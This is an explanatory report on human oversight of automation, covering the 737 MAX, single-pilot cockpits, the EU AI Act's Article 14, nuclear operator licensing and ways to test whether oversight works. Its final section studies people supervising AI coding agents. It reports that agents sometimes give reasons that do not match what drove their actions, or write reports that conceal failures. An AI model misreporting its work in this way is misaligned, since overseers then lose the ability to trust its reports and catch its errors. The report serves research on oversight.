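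Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once for each high-angle event, and never push the nose down harder than pilots could counter with the column. The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020. The redesign was a stronger remedy than the emergency directive because pilots would no longer have to diagnose most sensor faults quickly.

Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA brought in pilots of varying skill from around the world to re-evaluate the 737 MAX. Congress then required all such evaluations to include pilots of varying experience, some of them from foreign airlines. FAA specialists told Cardosi and colleagues that including foreign pilots would make results harder to interpret because their training and culture differ. That is a problem for a small test, but both MAX accidents involved airlines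 outside the United States, and a test that excludes foreign pilots cannot show how they would respond.

A more basic weakness is that the FAA's tests of how much training a new model requires usually include only two or three crews besides the agency's own pilots. If three crews all succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent. Cardosi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no valid method could reliably predict how pilots would behave in actual operations. Manufacturers are trying to improve on this. *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*, a page from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, lists published methods for predicting crew errors (2024) and for choosing representative test pilots (2025).

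### Adaptive automation

The arrangements described so far fix in advance who acts, but adaptive automation shifts tasks between the person and the machine as conditions change. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from static automation, which keeps the same division of work, and adaptable automation, which lets the operator change that division. Adaptable automation gives a busy pilot the extra task of choosing a setting. An adaptive system makes the choice itself, using information such as brain activity, eye movements, task performance or the phase of flight.

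Experiments have found some benefits from shifting work between person and machine during a task. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated monitoring task to participants for ten minutes mid-session. When the automation resumed, these participants caught more of its failures than people who had never taken the task back. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) had people supervise several simulated robotic vehicles, and switched on an aid only when a participant began to miss changes on a map. Participants noticed more changes and reported less workload than when the aid was always on or always off. Wilson and Russell (2007) used brain and heart signals from ten people to decide when to help them control simulated drones, which also improved performance.

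These were small laboratory studies, and they do not show that a machine can safely reassign control during an unfamiliar emergency. The machine's estimate of the person's state is a new source of error, because a raised heart rate may mean startle, fear or useful effort, and each may need a different response. The system can also oscillate, taking a task when workload rises and returning it as soon as workload falls. Engineers can prevent this by setting the threshold for returning a task well below the one for taking it, but the system will then respond more slowly to a real change. Vogl and colleagues recommend that the system clearly signal when and why control is moving and give ample warning before the automation gives up control, though a fast-spreading fault may not leave enough time.

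### Reducing airline crews

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, and perhaps later having a single pilot for the whole flight. European rules require at least two pilots on large airliners. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of whether the change could be as safe as present practice. The study concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying the cruise with one pilot would be equally safe with current cockpits.

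The main evidence comes from *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), which draws on interviews, a survey, earlier research and two sets of simulator experiments. One problem is detecting when a pilot flying alone has become ill. An earlier simulation suggested that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras and heart monitors are not yet as good as a colleague at detecting this, especially when the pilot is only partly incapacitated. Software could look for illogical control inputs, but a pilot in cruise may make no inputs for a long time.

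Waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a two-person crew. Grogginess after sleep (sleep inertia) can last up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure required newly woken pilots to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most found this hard, especially when the captain had been asleep. Crews in one experiment handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest. However, few crews took part, and the rested pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the result is weak evidence of how well a pilot woken by the fire would perform.

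A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one scenario the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Automation can check predictable entries, but Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for the full range of a colleague's checks. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the planned rest periods lasted two and a half hours and healthy pilots need a break after a little more than two.

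EASA found only that equal safety remains unproven, which is a weaker claim than saying the proposal is more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some systems meant to support a lone pilot, so those systems might perform better than the study could assume. EASA plans to focus on "smart cockpit" technology in aircraft that still have two pilots. Airlines could then measure how quickly a monitoring system detects an ill or drowsy pilot, and how often it raises a false alarm, while a second pilot is there to take over.

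## Human oversight as a legal safeguard, including for AI

European rules require two pilots in large airliners, and nobody has yet shown that one would be as safe. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also relies on people as a safeguard, but it demands much less evidence that they can do the job. It requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Human oversight is a person's duty and practical ability to monitor an automated system, judge its output and correct or stop it.

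### What Article 14 requires

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that includes the amendments of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

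- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, summarise Article 26 as requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They point out that the Act does not specify how to maintain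 that competence when AI does the routine work, or how to verify it for a period when an automated component is unavailable.

The AI Act is one of the few laws that name a psychological bias, but its provision on automation bias may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and working context cause the bias. Awareness is also a weak remedy. In Skitka's experiment, training reduced commission errors only modestly and did not reduce omission errors. A provider might satisfy the Act's wording with a page of training material that leaves overseers no better at noticing faults.

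The stop button has a similar limitation, because stopping some processes does not make them safe. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut itself down within eight seconds, but its core still melted. An aircraft in cruise needs somebody to fly it after the autopilot disconnects.

### Which control systems it covers, and when

Annex III to the Act lists high-risk uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component in managing or operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example from the preamble is a system that monitors water pressure.

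The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the legal definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that schedules a waterworks' pumps to save electricity would therefore probably qualify if a fault could let untreated water into the supply, but not if the worst result were a larger electricity bill.

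Many of the systems in earlier sections fall outside Article 14. Aircraft come under separate European aviation law, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly, but the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules. The 2026 amendments extended this duty to more parts of aviation law. Military systems such as Patriot are exempt. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a controller like MCAS would probably not count as AI even if it were used in a power station.

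The duties do not apply to anyone yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments delaying them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. The legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

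Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a private water company installs an AI leak detector in November 2027, Article 14 will apply to the detector only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The amendments also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

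### Nuclear licences and staffing

American rules for nuclear reactors are far more specific about the people in charge. The NRC licenses each operator individually, and its long-standing staffing rule sets a minimum crew for conventional plants. Gan and Gan describe the requirements for keeping a licence active.

| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | US rules for conventional reactors |
|---|---|---|
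| Who may oversee | People with the necessary competence, training and authority | People who hold a personal licence from the NRC |
| How many | Not specified for infrastructure | At least two senior operators and two operators per shift for one running reactor |
| Recent practice | Not specified | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter |
| Repeat testing | Not specified | An operating test every year |

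A licensed person must be at the controls at all times. An operator who works too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, and all operators must practise specified abnormal events every year. Airline pilots must similarly have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

These rules ensure competence better than a general demand for it, but they mostly measure the amount of practice. A reactor operator can complete seven uneventful shifts in a quarter without diagnosing anything, so the annual test and simulator exercises matter more. Regulators can also struggle to measure practice. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was not well positioned to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, three years after the agency had encouraged airlines to let them do so.

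The AI Act covers examination marking and recruitment as well as power supply, so it could not easily set shift lengths. It leaves such detail to technical standards, which European standards bodies are still writing. Regulators can also adapt detailed rules to evidence. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan from the reactor company NuScale to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room with three licensed operators, after crews tested this arrangement in a simulator.

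### What nuclear and aviation regulators say about AI

Regulators in both industries have approached AI mainly through plans and guidance. The NRC's 2023 strategy describes a scale of autonomy, from AI that informs a person's decision to AI that acts without human involvement. In a 2024 paper, the NRC and the British and Canadian nuclear regulators advised developers to consider a system's autonomy together with the consequences of its failure, but the paper created no new legal requirements.

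The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that engineers finish training before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use, which is harder to certify because its behaviour can change after the tests. It also warns against treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. EASA divides AI into systems that assist people, systems that work with them as a team, and more advanced automation. In late 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to meet the AI Act's requirements.

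Both aviation regulators want evidence about the AI before it enters service, as well as evidence about the person supervising it. Checking the AI beforehand makes sense because even a good overseer can correct only some of a poor system's errors. But the 737 MAX shows that certification can fail when it relies on untested assumptions about how people will respond.

### Turning "effective" into a test

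*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. That is the right goal, but serious accidents in control systems are too rare for a regulator to measure directly whether oversight achieves it.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to assess oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, which might confirm that a stop button exists and that somebody has told overseers about automation bias. A checklist is cheap but does not show that oversight works. An auditor can instead have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. Such tests need specialist staff, may not transfer from one workplace to another, and may need repeating after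 a software update or a change of personnel. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by testing people when a checklist gives an unclear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

The research in earlier sections suggests four conditions that a regulator could test.

| Condition | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
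| The overseer can see the fault | Share of inserted faults reported during ordinary work, and the number of false alarms |
| There is time to act | Slowest 5 per cent of response times, compared with the time before harm |
| The overseer has the skill and authority to act | Performance with the automation switched off; results of unannounced stop drills |
| The overseer is not relying on the system being checked | Share of faults caught when the system's own alarms or explanations are wrong |

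A usable test of the first condition can be fairly small. If overseers catch all of 29 inserted faults, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 90 per cent of similar faults. If they miss one, the test needs 46 faults to support the same conclusion. Overseers should not know when the faults will come, since people detect more when they expect a test. The result would apply only to faults like those inserted, so a water company that tested only large leaks would learn little about whether its overseers catch slow ones.

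Response times need to cover the whole takeover, including the time a person needs to recover from other work. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that drivers need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking control of an automated vehicle. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 825 metres in that time. The NRC already requires a comparison of the time available with the time needed when operators are to serve as a backup for a plant's digital safety equipment.

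An overseer's authority is harder to measure than their skill, because a job description may give them the right to stop a system while their manager punishes every stop. A regulator could interview overseers and examine what happened after past interventions. A low override rate may mean that the system works well or that people approve everything. Deliberately inserting faults to see whether overseers catch them would help distinguish the two. A stop drill would also show how long the system takes to halt and whether the resulting state is safe.

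The last condition, independence, is the easiest to overlook. Gan and Gan model an organisation in which experts and an automated checker both look for errors. As the checker improves, each unit of human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In their illustration, an organisation with a highly informative checker detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. With a less informative checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75 per cent.

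These results come from a model with chosen values, not from measurements of a workplace, and the weaker organisation nearly catches up within ten periods because it starts retraining immediately. They still show why a test with the usual tools switched on can be misleading. When the checker fails, the organisation can raise detection from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent by accepting false alarms on 20 per cent of good work instead of 5 per cent. Its staff become readier to report errors but no better at telling good work from bad, as their sensitivity (d′) is about 0.86 in both cases.

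Overseers' skill must also stay above the required minimum until new training takes effect. Suppose an organisation loses 10 per cent of its checking ability in each period, and new training takes effect only in the fourth. To still meet the minimum after three periods of loss, it must start with about 1.37 times that minimum, because 1.37 × 0.9³ is about 1. A regulator could estimate the rate of loss by repeatedly testing the same overseers without the checker.

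### Green's critique and the reply

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, objects to treating human oversight as a safeguard without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring it still makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, because a person appears to have the final say. When the algorithm causes harm, attention shifts to that person and away from the company that sold it and the agency that chose to use it.

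The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong for control systems. In several of the experiments described earlier, experts corrected some of the machine's errors but adopted others. Green was writing about government decisions, such as who receives a benefit, where people may disagree about the right answer and never learn whether they were wrong. A control-room operator can often see the result of a bad decision, though possibly too late to correct it.

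Oversight rules do harm if they make a bad algorithm acceptable to an agency that would otherwise have rejected it. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway with no oversight, even weak oversight may help. Researchers can rarely observe what an agency would have done without the rule, so the claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is plausible but hard to test.

Real cases lend some support to the concern about blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person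 in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. Courts do sometimes hold companies responsible, as in the convictions of Air France and Airbus over flight 447.

Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose treating the person watching the system as one layer of protection, with developers also monitoring the system's performance over days or weeks and compliance staff able to demand changes. Suppose automatic limits block 90 per cent of a system's dangerous actions and an overseer catches 40 per cent of the rest. Then 6 per cent get through, compared with 60 per cent if the overseer is the only safeguard. This assumes the overseer is as good at catching the actions that slip past the limits as the others, which may be optimistic.

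Testing oversight in use would answer much of Green's objection, and he proposes something similar. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that people can oversee it, and submit both to public review before adopting it. The remaining dispute is over what should happen when a test fails. A failed test has to be able to stop a deployment, because if a regulator only orders more training, the flawed system stays in use and Green's objection still applies.

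### People supervising coding agents

Overseers increasingly have to judge AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well 36 people supervised an agent that wrote code. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python programming skills as intermediate.

Each participant completed six short tasks. In two, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, it made an error that caused an automatic check to fail, and a comment exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it made a silent error, which passed the check. According to the instructions, the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

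They corrected 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results, or 39 per cent. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
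| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Corrected it by this route | 26 |

(Participants corrected two more errors in other ways.)

Checks that were too general caused the largest loss. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, but its answer is weak evidence if it had misunderstood the requirement. In five cases, people produced evidence of the error but did not realise what it meant.

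An auditor who counted reviews would have concluded that people did extra checks in 92 per cent of these tasks, but the time they spent was a better indicator of whether they corrected the error. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they corrected it. Finding and fixing an error takes time, so the longer sessions may partly result from success. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

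Participants with more programming skill corrected more silent errors, but those with more experience of agents did no better. Beginners corrected about 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen their results. They targeted their checks better in the second round, but their confidence was no better calibrated.

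A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They corrected 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the finding needs to be replicated. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent, and some participants said they tried less hard because the stakes were low. The overall rate of 39 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how professional programmers would perform on their own projects.

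Interviews suggest that professionals take some of the same shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Interviews cannot show how many errors these habits let through.

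### What carries over from cockpits and control rooms

The failures in the coding experiment resemble those of people who supervise older automation. Participants relied on a passed check much as operators rely on an alarm staying silent, even though they knew the check's limits. Their confidence was a poor guide to their performance, as it was among pathologists using AI. Preserving unaided skill is probably important here too, because the people who caught the most errors were those who could program well themselves.

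Speed is a greater problem with agents. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to judge each one, the person can review 180, or 30 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users asked repeatedly for permission stop paying attention to what they approve. This looks like the habitual approval that can undermine consent in other automated systems, but agents can make requests much more often.

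Agents also do a wider variety of things. A reactor has a known set of pumps and valves, and engineers can list many of the ways they fail. An agent with access to a company's computers may edit files, send messages or make payments in combinations nobody planned. Inserted faults are therefore a less complete test, and an overseer can know one part of the work well but not another. Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced developers who relied too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

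The most distinctive difference is that an agent, unlike a faulty gauge, can give a fluent reason for believing its wrong output. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes give reasons that do not match what drove their actions, or write reports that conceal failures. An overseer who relies on such a report is depending on the system being checked. It is still unclear how much this worsens supervision, because the coding experiment did not compare different explanations. A direct test would show trained overseers the same errors with an accurate explanation, a misleading one or none.

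Agents are easier to supervise in some ways. An aircraft keeps moving while its pilot thinks, but a change to a computer program can usually wait until somebody has checked it. Organisations can let agents work on copies of files, make their actions reversible, and hold payments or deletions until a person approves them. In Perrow's terms, this loosens the coupling. Approval works only if the overseer has few enough actions to examine each one properly.
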